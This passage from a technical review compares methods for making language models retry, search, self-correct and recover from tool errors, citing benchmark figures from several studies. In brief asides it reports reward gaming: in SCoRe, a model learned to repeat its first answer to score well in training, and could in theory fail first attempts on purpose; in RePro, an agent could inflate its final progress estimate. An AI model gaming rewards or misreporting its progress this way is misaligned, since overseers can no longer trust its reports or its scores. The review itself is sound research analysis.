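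- Retry: GPT-4 writes a program, and the system runs it on the example tests in the problem description. If it fails any of them, GPT-4 receives the same prompt again, for up to five attempts. The temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens, stays at 0. The attempts can still differ because these models are not perfectly repeatable even at that setting.
- Warming: This works in the same way, but the temperature rises to 0.3 for the second and third attempts and 0.5 for the last two.
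- Escalation: A cheap model, Llama 3 8B, makes the first attempt. After each failure, the system moves to a more expensive model, ending with GPT-4.

None of the three gives the model its failed program, the error message or any other information about what went wrong. The tests only determine whether the system stops.

The table gives the average accuracy on all 164 HumanEval problems and the total cost of one run. In the main test, the researchers ran each system five times with a GPT-4 model from April 2024. They repeated the experiment with versions from June 2023, in case newer models had seen more of the benchmark in training.

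| System | Accuracy, April 2024 (%) | Cost ($) | Accuracy, June 2023 (%) | Cost ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one answer | 89.6 | 1.93 | 86.5 | 2.94 |
| Retry | 92.0 | 2.51 | 88.8 | 3.95 |
| Warming | 93.2 | 2.45 | 90.6 | 3.88 |
| Escalation | 85.0 | 0.27 | 87.6 | 0.42 |
| Reflexion | 87.8 | 3.90 | 80.2 | 8.29 |
| LDB | 93.3 | 6.36 | 91.2 | 9.31 |
| LATS | 88.0 | 134.50 | 83.5 | 360.02 |

With the newer model, Reflexion cost twice as much as a single answer and solved slightly fewer problems. Plain retrying solved about seven more problems than Reflexion and cost about a third less. Reflexion's best run (90.9%) scored below the worst run of plain retrying (91.4%). With the older model, Reflexion scored 6.3 points lower than a single answer.

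This is strong evidence against using Reflexion on HumanEval, but it does not isolate the effect of written lessons, because the systems used different tests. The baselines used the examples in the problem description, which are correct. Reflexion ran with its original settings, in which the model writes its own tests, and those tests can reject a correct program. A version of Reflexion that used the example tests might have done better. However, developers would have the same examples, and running them takes almost no compute.

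Escalation scored below a single GPT-4 answer in the main test, partly because wrong programs from the cheaper models sometimes passed the example tests and then failed the official ones. Some users might still prefer escalation because it cost only 27 cents.

Reflexion's original HumanEval gain, from 80.1% to 91.0%, depended partly on the low starting score. GPT-4 without an agent scored higher than 80.1% in both of Kapoor and colleagues' tests. They also found that Shinn and colleagues had left out three problems without reporting it, all of which lacked example tests. If Reflexion had failed all three, its score would have been 89.3%, so the omission explains at most 1.7 points of the gain.

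Kapoor and colleagues left open whether reflection and debugging help with code generation, but suggested that they might help more on harder tasks. The 2026 experiment with large optimisation problems gives some support to that suggestion, since retries with the old code and a diagnosis succeeded far more often than fresh starts.

### Code repair against fresh samples at an equal budget

In a fair test, a system without repair gets as many programs as a system with it. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, set up their comparison in this way. A model first writes *n* independent programs. If none passes the tests, it explains what is wrong with each one and writes *r* repairs for it. The number of programs is then at most

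*k* = *n* + *nr*

and the baseline gets *k* independent programs. Both methods count as successful if any of their programs passes the full set of tests.

The researchers tested Code Llama 13B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on HumanEval and on 300 problems from APPS, which ranges from introductory exercises to competition problems. Whether repair helped depended on how they divided the budget between writing new programs and repairing existing ones. For GPT-4 on APPS, ten programs with one repair each did 1.05 times as well as 20 independent programs, but two programs with ten repairs each did 0.97 times as well as 22 independent programs.

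Repair raised GPT-4's success rate on APPS by at most 8% in relative terms. On HumanEval, the largest gains were 10% for Code Llama and 3% for GPT-3.5, which already solved most of the problems. GPT-3.5 gained little on APPS overall, but up to 34% on the competition problems. With small budgets, repair often brought no gain.

Olausson and colleagues explain that a larger set of first programs is more likely to contain one that is nearly right and therefore easier to repair. Repairing a program ten times is less useful if its basic idea is wrong. Reflexion uses its whole budget to revise a single first program. This is consistent with the anchoring on failed programs that Verma found in 2026.

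Counting programs slightly favours repair, because it leaves out the explanations. When Olausson and colleagues counted all the tokens that the model wrote, the overall trends stayed the same. The 2026 tests also favoured repair by giving each method an equal number of retries. Verma's model had more to read when it received its old program and the test output, so the same amount of computation could have allowed more fresh attempts.

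The quality of the explanation made a large difference. GPT-3.5's repairs of its own APPS programs mostly did no better than fresh samples, but they beat fresh samples at every budget when GPT-4 wrote the explanations. This does not show that using GPT-4 for explanations saves money, because the budget counted programs and GPT-4 was much more expensive than GPT-3.5. It might have been better to let GPT-4 write the programs.

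In another experiment, 16 people wrote explanations for 40 of GPT-4's failed programs, with two people explaining each program. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from each explanation. The table shows the percentage of repairs that passed the tests.

| Difficulty | GPT-4's explanations | Human explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6 | 62.2 |
| Interview | 19.3 | 45.7 |
| Competition | 3.7 | 14.7 |
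| All | 33.3 | 52.6 |

Of GPT-4's 80 explanations, 32 were clearly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 written by people. People sometimes wrote that they were unsure, but GPT-4 never did. The study did not record how long people took to write their explanations, so it cannot show whether their help was worth the cost.

### CRITIC against a vote among samples

Self-consistency is a simple alternative to CRITIC for answering questions. The model answers the same question several times with random sampling, and the system keeps the most common answer. This method needs no tools, critiques or answer key. Gou and colleagues used 10 samples for the OpenAI models and 20 for LLaMA-2.

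The table gives exact match scores for the two OpenAI models.

| Model | Method | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | Vote among 10 samples | 44.6 | 67.3 | 34.9 |
| text-davinci-003 | CRITIC | 50.0 | 72.7 | 38.7 |
| ChatGPT | Vote among 10 samples | 52.6 | 75.4 | 35.8 |
| ChatGPT | CRITIC | 62.0 | 75.1 | 40.3 |

Counting the LLaMA-2 models, CRITIC scored higher than voting in 13 of 15 comparisons. The clearest exception was LLaMA-2 13B on TriviaQA, where voting scored 64.7% and CRITIC scored 57.5%. Searching should help more than voting when the model lacks a fact, because voting adds no new information.

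Gou and colleagues did not control for the computation or time that voting and CRITIC each used. Voting over ten samples may well generate more text than CRITIC's one to three rounds, but CRITIC also has to wait for searches. The samples can be generated at the same time, whereas each round of CRITIC depends on the previous one, so voting could give the user an answer sooner even if it takes more computation.

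### FLARE against simpler ways to decide when to search

*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 methods of deciding when a model should search. Eight were recent systems, including FLARE, DRAGIN and SeaKR, and 27 were general measures of uncertainty. All used Llama 3.1 8B and the same Wikipedia search, and were tested on 500 questions from each of six datasets.

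The general uncertainty measures score the whole answer. One of them, the highest entropy of any token in the answer, resembles FLARE's check for the least probable token. The model first answers without documents, and a small classifier uses the uncertainty score to decide whether to search. If the classifier chooses to search, the system searches once and the model answers again.

The table shows the percentage of answers that contained the reference answer, and the average number of model calls and of searches per question across the six datasets. SQuAD contains questions about Wikipedia passages, and MuSiQue contains difficult multi-step questions. Adaptive-RAG uses a trained classifier to choose between no search, one search and several searches.

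| Method | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Model calls | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 44.6 | 17.6 | 63.6 | 31.8 | 28.6 | 10.6 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Always search once | 49.6 | 31.2 | 61.0 | 37.4 | 41.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Highest token entropy | 50.6 | 31.2 | 65.0 | 37.6 | 41.4 | 10.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 49.6 | 28.6 | 62.8 | 45.4 | 41.4 | 14.0 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
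| FLARE | 45.0 | 23.8 | 64.8 | 42.4 | 37.2 | 9.0 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| DRAGIN | 48.0 | 29.8 | 66.6 | 45.6 | 43.0 | 13.4 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| SeaKR | 40.6 | 26.8 | 65.6 | 39.8 | 42.4 | 11.8 | 13.1 | 1.6 |

FLARE scored lower than a single search on four of the six datasets, although it made more than twice as many searches. It did better on TriviaQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. The entropy measure matched or beat FLARE on every dataset except 2WikiMultihopQA, with half as many model calls. On TriviaQA, it beat FLARE by only one question.

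DRAGIN had the highest average accuracy in the table but required more computation than FLARE. Its advantage over a single search was largest on 2WikiMultihopQA, where it answered 41 more of the 500 questions correctly. Additional searches therefore seem worthwhile mainly when one fact is needed to find another. The most elaborate version of Rowen, which checks whether answers agree across languages and models, used about 61 model calls per question but was slightly less accurate on average than always searching once.

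The researchers concluded that uncertainty measures consistently outperform constant searching in accuracy and efficiency. Their figures support this on TriviaQA, where the system using the entropy measure searched for 22% of questions and scored four points higher. But on the three multi-step datasets, it searched for 95% to 100% of questions, so it differed little from constant searching, except that the model first wrote an answer that the system discarded. On HotpotQA, it answered two more questions out of 500 correctly than constant searching did.

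The comparison also disadvantages FLARE in some ways. The uncertainty measures used classifiers trained on each dataset, and the researchers reported the best one. FLARE kept its original settings, which Jiang and colleagues had chosen for a different model. Counting calls may overstate how much computation FLARE needs, because FLARE generates only a short passage in each call, while the simpler methods generate a whole answer.

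Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that most of the recent systems were poor at recognising whether the model already knew an answer. This was true even of DRAGIN, which scored well. It may have done so more because it used better queries and searched repeatedly than because it searched at the right time.

### Deciding from the question alone

An uncertainty measure requires the model to write something before the system can decide whether to search. *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (Marina, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025) removed this step by predicting from the question whether a search would help. Its classifiers used features such as the type of question, how many people view the Wikipedia pages of the people or things it mentions, and how many facts about them a knowledge graph contains. The model wrote only one answer, whether or not the system searched.

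The comparison used the same six question sets, model and type of search. A classifier based on page views scored 38.5% on average, practically the same as always searching (38.4%), with 20% fewer searches. The classifier matched the uncertainty measures but did worse than the more elaborate systems on 2WikiMultihopQA, where it scored 35.6% and DRAGIN, which can search repeatedly, scored 45.6%.

Most of the saving came from TriviaQA, where the page-view classifier searched for only 15% of questions. It scored 63.2%, slightly below the 63.6% scored by never searching. The classifier correctly learned that TriviaQA needs few searches, which is useful, but there is little sign that it identified which questions a search would help with. On SQuAD, it searched for every question.

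Better decisions about whether to search could in principle improve accuracy a great deal. Marina and colleagues also list scores for an ideal system that always decides correctly whether to search. It would reach 60.8% on Natural Questions and 50.0% on 2WikiMultihopQA, higher than any real method in the comparison, with fewer than one search per question on average. Because the system uses oracle feedback, these scores are an upper limit for the decision to search once or not at all.

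### Calls, waiting time and access

The table compares the three methods with the simpler ones. Extra calls are those beyond a single attempt or answer.

| Method | Extra model calls | Waiting time | Required access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | One reflection and a whole new trial after each failure; up to 341 calls for an ALFWorld task | Trials run one after another | A task that can restart and a way to detect failure |
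| CRITIC | A check and a rewrite in each round, with interruptions for searches | Grows linearly with the number of rounds | A search engine, interpreter or other tool |
| Direct FLARE | About *m*(1 + *p*) − 1; 14 for ten sentences at *p* = 0.5 | Writing stops for each search, and rewriting takes additional time | Token probabilities and a search engine |
| Retry or warming | One for each failed attempt | Attempts run one after another | Tests that recognise a correct program |
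| Independent samples | *k* − 1 for *k* samples | About as long as one attempt if all run at once | Tests, or answers that the system can compare in a vote |
| One search at the start | None | One search | A search engine |
| Highest token entropy | One if the system searches | One search and a second answer, if needed | The model's probabilities for possible tokens, a trained classifier and a search engine |
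| Question-only classifier | None | At most one search | A trained classifier, data about the question and a search engine |

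## Training models to search, check and revise

In Reflexion, CRITIC and direct FLARE, a hand-written program decides when the model should try again, check its draft or search. Training can instead change the model's weights so that it makes these decisions itself, and the program only carries out the actions the model outputs, such as a search. Training takes far more work than writing a prompt, but the model can learn from thousands of cases instead of a few worked examples.

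### Self-RAG: tokens that request and grade evidence

Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, added special tokens to a model's vocabulary and trained the model to write them alongside ordinary text.

| Token | What it judges | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Whether documents would help with the next sentence | Yes, no, continue |
| IsRel | Whether a passage is useful for the task | Relevant, irrelevant |
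| IsSup | Whether the passage supports the sentence | Fully, partially, not at all |
| IsUse | Whether the response is useful | 5 to 1 |

Before each sentence, the model writes a Retrieve token. If the value is "yes", the program searches with the user's input and the previous sentence. The model then writes one possible next sentence from each passage and grades them all with the other three tokens. The program ranks the candidates by

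score = *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, *d*, *y₍<ₜ₎*) + Σ *w_G* *s_G*

where *d* is the passage and *s_G* is the probability of the best value for token type *G*, as a share of the probability of all its values. If the model gives "fully supported" 0.6, "partially" 0.3 and "not at all" 0.1, then *s* is 0.6. The developer chooses the weights *w_G*, so a system for factual questions can put more weight on support without further training.

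The developer can also make the program search whenever the probability of "yes" exceeds a threshold. FLARE's trigger uses a threshold too, but it applies to token probabilities that show how sure the model is of its wording, while the probability of "yes" reflects whether to search. A trained token could therefore trigger a search for a fact that the model would state confidently.

To create the training data, Asai and colleagues had GPT-4 label 4,000 to 20,000 examples for each type of token. They trained a critic model, based on Llama 2 7B, to imitate these labels. It agreed with GPT-4 more than 90% of the time for most token types. The critic then inserted the tokens into a large set of texts, and the final model learned to predict both the text and the tokens, so it doesn't need the critic when answering.

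Asai and colleagues tested models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on six tasks. The models did better than Llama 2 chat on all six and better than ChatGPT with retrieval on four. But they learned from GPT-4's labels for when a search would help, and the training included no check of whether a search led to a better answer.

### Search-R1: a reward for the final answer only

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to make that check part of the training. The model reasons in writing and can search at any point by putting a query between two search tags. The program runs the query and adds three Wikipedia passages to the text, and the model continues. The model can take up to four actions, each a search or an answer. If it writes neither, the program adds a sentence telling it to rethink.

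The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. The model gets no separate reward for searching, finding a good passage or reasoning well.

Jin and colleagues tried two training algorithms, PPO and GRPO. One step of GRPO works as follows:

1. The model answers a question five times with random sampling, searching as it sees fit.
2. The program gives each answer a reward. Suppose two are right, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0.
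3. It subtracts the average reward, 0.4, and divides by the standard deviation, 0.49. The result, called the advantage, is about +1.22 for the right answers and −0.82 for the wrong ones.
4. It changes the weights to make the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. This includes the tokens in the search queries.

The last step maximises the following value, averaged over tokens, minus a small penalty for drifting away from the original model:

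min(*ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 0.8, 1.2) × *A*)

Here *A* is the advantage and *ρ* is a token's new probability divided by its old one. The limits of 0.8 and 1.2 remove any benefit from changing a token's probability by more than 20% in the desired direction in one update. If all five answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

The calculation leaves out the retrieved passages because otherwise the model would also be trained to produce the text that the search engine returned. With PPO, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1% when the researchers left the passages out and 34.3% when they included them.

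The main results come from PPO, which uses a second network to estimate the expected reward instead of averaging the rewards of several answers. It learned more slowly than GRPO but was more stable. The table shows exact match scores in per cent for Qwen2.5 7B. IRCoT prompts a model to alternate between reasoning and searching.

| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | Average of seven datasets |
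|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search, no training | 13.4 | 40.8 | 18.3 | 25.0 | 18.1 |
| One search at the start | 34.9 | 58.5 | 29.9 | 23.5 | 30.4 |
| IRCoT | 22.4 | 47.8 | 13.3 | 14.9 | 23.9 |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 29.7 | 53.9 | 24.2 | 27.3 | 27.6 |
| Search-R1 | 48.0 | 63.8 | 43.3 | 38.2 | 43.1 |

On average, Search-R1 scored 12.7 points higher than the same model with a single search and 19.2 points higher than IRCoT. It was trained only on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, but it also improved on the other five datasets. Without training, this small model did worse when it searched repeatedly than when it searched once.

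Some of the gain came from reinforcement learning itself, which raised the average from 18.1% to 27.6% even without a search engine, perhaps partly because the model learned to give answers in the form that exact match requires. The 15.5-point gap between the two trained models is therefore a better measure of what searching contributed. Search-R1's advantage over a single search was greater with a larger model. With 3 billion parameters, the best version of Search-R1, trained with GRPO, scored 33.6%, compared with 27.0% for a single search. With 14 billion, the scores were 47.9% and 28.1%.

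In one example, the question is where the singer behind the perfume "Curious" was born. The model trained without search assumed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered Houston. Search-R1 looked up the perfume, found that it was Britney Spears's, and searched for her birthplace, which is McComb, Mississippi. It then searched for the location of McComb. Jin and colleagues describe this third search as the model verifying its answer. But just before it, the model wrote that it needed to find out which city and state "McComb, Mississippi" was, so it may simply have been confused.

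The model searched more often as training went on, and the reward did not discourage unnecessary searches. The model averaged 40.0% when trained with five passages per search, lower than when trained with three.

*ReSearch* (2025), from the same month, also uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to search while it reasons, without examples of reasoning to imitate. In both methods, the model writes its own search commands, as in the weaker variant of FLARE, but it learns from the results of its searches instead of from a prompt. Neither method needs access to token probabilities after training.

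### SCoRe: learning to make a second attempt

Revising an answer is harder without the new information that a search provides, and models that were only prompted to do it often changed right answers to wrong ones. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested whether training could change this. The model solves a problem, is told there might be an error, and writes a second solution. It is given the same message whether or not the first solution was right.

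The obvious approach is to collect successful corrections and train the model to imitate them. Kumar and colleagues tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, using two methods. The first, STaR, used cases where the model had corrected itself, and the second paired wrong solutions with right ones to the same problem. They also tried adding examples where both solutions were right, to teach the model when to leave an answer alone. The table includes their own method, SCoRe, and gives percentages of all test problems.

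| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR, with right answers added | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pairs | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pairs, with right answers added | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

One of the two problems with imitation was that the model learned to correct mistakes made by an earlier version of itself, whose solutions were stored in the training data. As training on pairs continued, the model became better at correcting the stored solutions but worse at correcting its own new ones.

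The other was that the model could do well in training by giving its best answer first and then repeating it. The version trained on pairs with right answers added did this, and never corrected a wrong answer or changed a right answer to a wrong one.

Ordinary reinforcement learning solves the first problem, because the model practises on its own mistakes, but it does not solve the second. Both attempts became more accurate, but the gap in accuracy between them did not grow, and the model soon learned to keep its first answer most of the time.

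SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt and penalises the model if its first attempts change much from those of the original model. It has to earn the reward by revising. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

bonus = *α*(*r₂* − *r₁*)

where *r₁* and *r₂* are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and *α* is a positive number, preferably above 1. If *α* is 2, the second attempt earns 3 for repairing a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one, 0 for leaving a wrong answer wrong and −2 for spoiling a right one.

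The results show little sign that the model learned to earn the bonus by getting its first attempt wrong, though this is possible in theory. First attempts on MATH became more accurate, and accuracy on HumanEval first attempts fell only from 53.7% to 52.4%, or about two problems.

On MATH, the second attempt was 4.4 points more accurate than the first, a net gain of 22 of the 500 test problems. On HumanEval, Gemini 1.0 Pro's accuracy rose by 12.2 points between attempts, from 52.4% to 64.6%, although the model had trained on a different benchmark, MBPP. Kumar and colleagues also report larger figures, such as 15.6 points on MATH, which is the difference between the 4.4-point gain and the model's 11.2-point loss before this training.

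Most of the improvement on MATH came from changing fewer correct answers to incorrect ones. The repair rate rose from 9.7% to 14.5%, while the damage rate fell from 30.0% to 2.3%. By the earlier formula, these changes raise the break-even initial accuracy from 24% to 86%.

One of the published repairs shows how the model can find an error without new information. The problem was to find the remainder when (*n* + 2)(*n* + 4)(*n* + 6) is divided by 7, given that *n* divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 2. The model correctly reduced the product to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 but gave the remainder as 1. On the second attempt, it replaced the 8 with 1 before multiplying, got 24 and gave the correct remainder, 3.

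Revision also helped more than additional samples. With 32 solutions per problem, voting among independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while splitting the 32 evenly between first attempts and revisions raised it by 10.5 points. Kumar and colleagues trained only one round of revision, so further rounds may help less.

The results do not contradict Kamoi and colleagues, who found no good evidence that models improve their answers on general tasks when prompted to give themselves feedback. SCoRe needs an answer key throughout training, though not when the trained model is in use.

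### Re-ReST and SAMULE: training on reflections

Reflexion's approach of using feedback to reflect on failed attempts can also help produce training data. *Re-ReST* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) builds on self-training, in which a model attempts many tasks and then trains on its successes. Hard tasks produce few successes, so Re-ReST adds a second model, the reflector, which uses feedback from the environment to correct each failed attempt. If the corrected version succeeds, it joins the training data.

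In ALFWorld, the researchers detected failures with Reflexion's rule, which flags repeated actions and attempts that run too long. The agent, based on Llama 2 7B, succeeded in 8.9% of the test tasks before training, 37.3% after ordinary self-training and 51.4% after Re-ReST. The 14.1-point gain over ordinary self-training amounts to 19 of the 134 tasks. The reflector helped by raising the share of successful training samples from 11.2% to 48.0%.

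Re-ReST helped less where the agent already had more successes to learn from. On HotpotQA, Llama 2 13B scored 27.6% with self-training and 29.6% with Re-ReST, a difference of 10 questions out of 500. On MBPP, Code Llama 13B rose from 54.5% to 56.4%.

After training, the agent works without the reflector and gets one attempt, so it does not need feedback on whether that attempt failed. Dou and colleagues also tried keeping the reflector for HotpotQA. A vote among three answers and three revised answers scored 32.0%, compared with 30.8% for a vote among six ordinary answers. Using an answer key to choose among the same answers and revisions would have scored 36.8%. They did not compare Re-ReST with prompted Reflexion on the same model.

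Ge, Romeo and colleagues (2025), in *SAMULE*, did make such a comparison. They kept Reflexion's loop but trained a separate, smaller model to write the lessons. For the training data, a language model studied failures at three levels:

- For a single attempt, it compared the failed plan with a reference plan and explained the difference.
- For several attempts at one task, it built a list of error types and marked where each error occurred.
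- For attempts at different tasks, it grouped those with the same type of error and wrote general advice.

It then merged the results into one lesson for each attempt. The smaller model learned to write these lessons from the attempt alone, without the reference plan.

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the actor. TravelPlanner tasks require trip plans that meet many conditions, and NATURAL PLAN tasks require travel routes and meeting schedules. The baseline was ReAct for TravelPlanner and a prompt with worked examples for NATURAL PLAN.

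| Benchmark | Baseline | Reflexion | SAMULE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 4.4 | 5.6 | 20.0 |
| NATURAL PLAN, trips | 44.1 | 50.0 | 60.3 |
| NATURAL PLAN, meetings | 38.5 | 40.5 | 48.5 |

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the TravelPlanner scores were 9.4%, 16.7% and 29.4%. The actor's weights did not change in these tests, so better lessons can help without retraining the actor. This fits the earlier finding that reflections often fail because the diagnosis is wrong.

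SAMULE still scored 18.3% on TravelPlanner without the reference plans. Using them at both of the first two levels reduced the score to 15.6%, possibly because the model treated one valid plan as the only correct one.

Ge and colleagues also adapted the method to conversations, where an agent may not get a second trial. The agent predicts the user's next reply and reflects if the actual reply is very different. This version solved 55.3% of simulated airline customer service tasks, compared with 48.5% for Reflexion and 46.4% for ReAct.

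### Agent-Reflex: recovering from tool errors

*Agent-Reflex* trains the agent itself to recover from tool errors during a single attempt. The researchers first ran agents on nine benchmarks and collected 24,510 error messages from tools. A third were for unavailable servers, and others involved missing permissions, timeouts or invalid inputs. The researchers then built 557 simulated services, such as hotel booking and a database of academic papers, and randomly replaced tool responses with such errors, with a probability of 0.2.

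Nine language models attempted tasks in these services. An analyser model compared successes with failures on the same task and wrote 1,170 recovery rules. One rule for hotel booking is to recheck the booking record, because creating a payment link does not complete a booking.

The next stage turned the rules into training examples. The program rewound a failed attempt to just before its first mistake, showed Qwen3-8B the relevant rule and let it continue. If the model succeeded, the program stored the continuation but removed the rule from the prompt, so the model learned to apply the rule without being shown it. Other examples restarted the task or included a correction from a simulated user. Some simulated users gave wrong advice so that the model would not learn to accept every correction.

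The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which a quarter of the attempts used services that returned errors. A program also compared each token's probability with and without the rule in the prompt, and training reinforced the tokens that were more likely with the rule. This gave the model feedback on individual decisions as well as the final result.

All the scores in the table are for Qwen3-8B, in per cent.

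| Benchmark | No reflection or training | Reflexion | Agent-Reflex |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench | 11.4 | 6.8 | 17.5 |
| τ²-Bench | 26.2 | 34.5 | 62.1 |
| BFCL V4 | 40.4 | 42.7 | 52.9 |
| ACEBench | 54.0 | 64.0 | 78.0 |
| ToolSandbox | 69.1 | 75.4 | 82.5 |
| Average | 40.2 | 44.7 | 58.6 |

Agent-Reflex scored 13.9 points higher than Reflexion on average, but much of this comes from practice with tools rather than learning to reflect. EnvScaler, which trains the same model in simulated services without the recovery rules, averaged 50.9%, and a similar method, Agent-World, averaged 53.6%. The training on recovery may therefore account for about five to eight points.

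The clearest evidence for recovery comes from a separate benchmark that adds errors to tool responses and user messages. These errors threw Agent-Reflex off course in 28.5% of attempts, compared with 44.8% for EnvScaler and 56.1% for the untrained model. Among tool errors, Agent-Reflex's lead was largest when the response looked valid but was misleading. The rules come from a fixed set of services, so they may need updating when those services change.

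### Learning to judge progress in hindsight

An agent that can judge its own progress could also notice earlier that it is off course. In *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026) first tried prompting agents to do this. On WebShop, having GPT-5.1 estimate its progress before each action reduced its success rate from 42.8% to 36.3%. In one case, an agent mistook an available colour for one it had already selected and put its progress at 80%. Success rose to 47.3% when the prompt included examples of progress estimates written after the outcome was known.

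Their training method, RePro, is based on this difference. The agent estimates its progress before every action. When the task ends, it sees the result, reviews the whole attempt and estimates its progress at each step again. Training rewards the agent for success, for agreement between the two sets of estimates, and for progress between steps:

*r*(*t*) = *β*(*pₜ₊₁* − *pₜ*)

where *pₜ* is the later estimate for step *t*. Added up over an attempt of *T* steps, these rewards come to *β*(*p_T* − *p₁*), because all the estimates in between cancel out. The agent therefore cannot earn more in total by reporting false progress along the way, although it could still gain from an inflated final estimate.

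The table gives average success rates (%) near the end of training. The baseline also estimates its progress and uses reinforcement learning, but without the later review.

| Benchmark | Model | Baseline | RePro |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 67.2 | 76.1 |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5 3B | 68.2 | 79.7 |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5 7B | 74.7 | 80.5 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 78.5 | 96.0 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.4 | 97.5 |
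| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | Qwen3 4B | 74.1 | 81.6 |

The review does not explain every gain. Simply penalising badly formatted progress estimates gave the larger model 97.8% on ALFWorld, but RePro did better than this method on WebShop at all three model sizes.

The later estimates also became more informative. With the 3-billion-parameter model, they were on average 31.6 percentage points higher in successful attempts than in failed ones, whereas the baseline's estimates differed by 1.1 points. This comparison favors the later estimates, since the agent already knows the outcome when it makes them. Ma, Zheng and colleagues did not include Reflexion in their main comparison.

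### What still has to come from outside

Like FLARE, Search-R1 retrieves evidence in the middle of an answer. Self-RAG also grades its evidence, as CRITIC does, but before it keeps a sentence rather than after a complete draft. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex combine similar functions. In the bug-fixing experiment by Lin and colleagues, these agents chose when to run tests and could then revise their code, whereas a Reflexion or CRITIC program would have required similar steps. IBM's agents keep guidelines from earlier runs, much like Reflexion's memory, but these guidelines carry over to new tasks.

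Training can teach a model when to look for information, but information that did not exist during training has to come from an outside source. Search-R1 searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so it could not have found the Hertfordshire fire chief who took over in 2021, however well it had learned to search. Similarly, a model can learn to run tests, but the results depend on the program it has just written and on the quality of the tests.

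The table lists what each method needs from outside the model, first for training and then in use.

| Method | Needed for training | Needed in use |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RAG | GPT-4's judgements and a document collection | Documents |
| Search-R1 | Reference answers and a search engine | Documents |
| SCoRe | Reference answers or program tests | Only an instruction to revise |
| Re-ReST | Reference answers, tests or a success signal | The task's usual tools, but no success signal |
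| SAMULE | Outcomes and, in the main version, reference plans | A sign that the attempt failed or, in conversation, the user's replies |
| Agent-Reflex | Simulated services with programs that check success | Tool responses and any corrections from the user |
| RePro | A success signal and example reviews from another model | Observations after each action |
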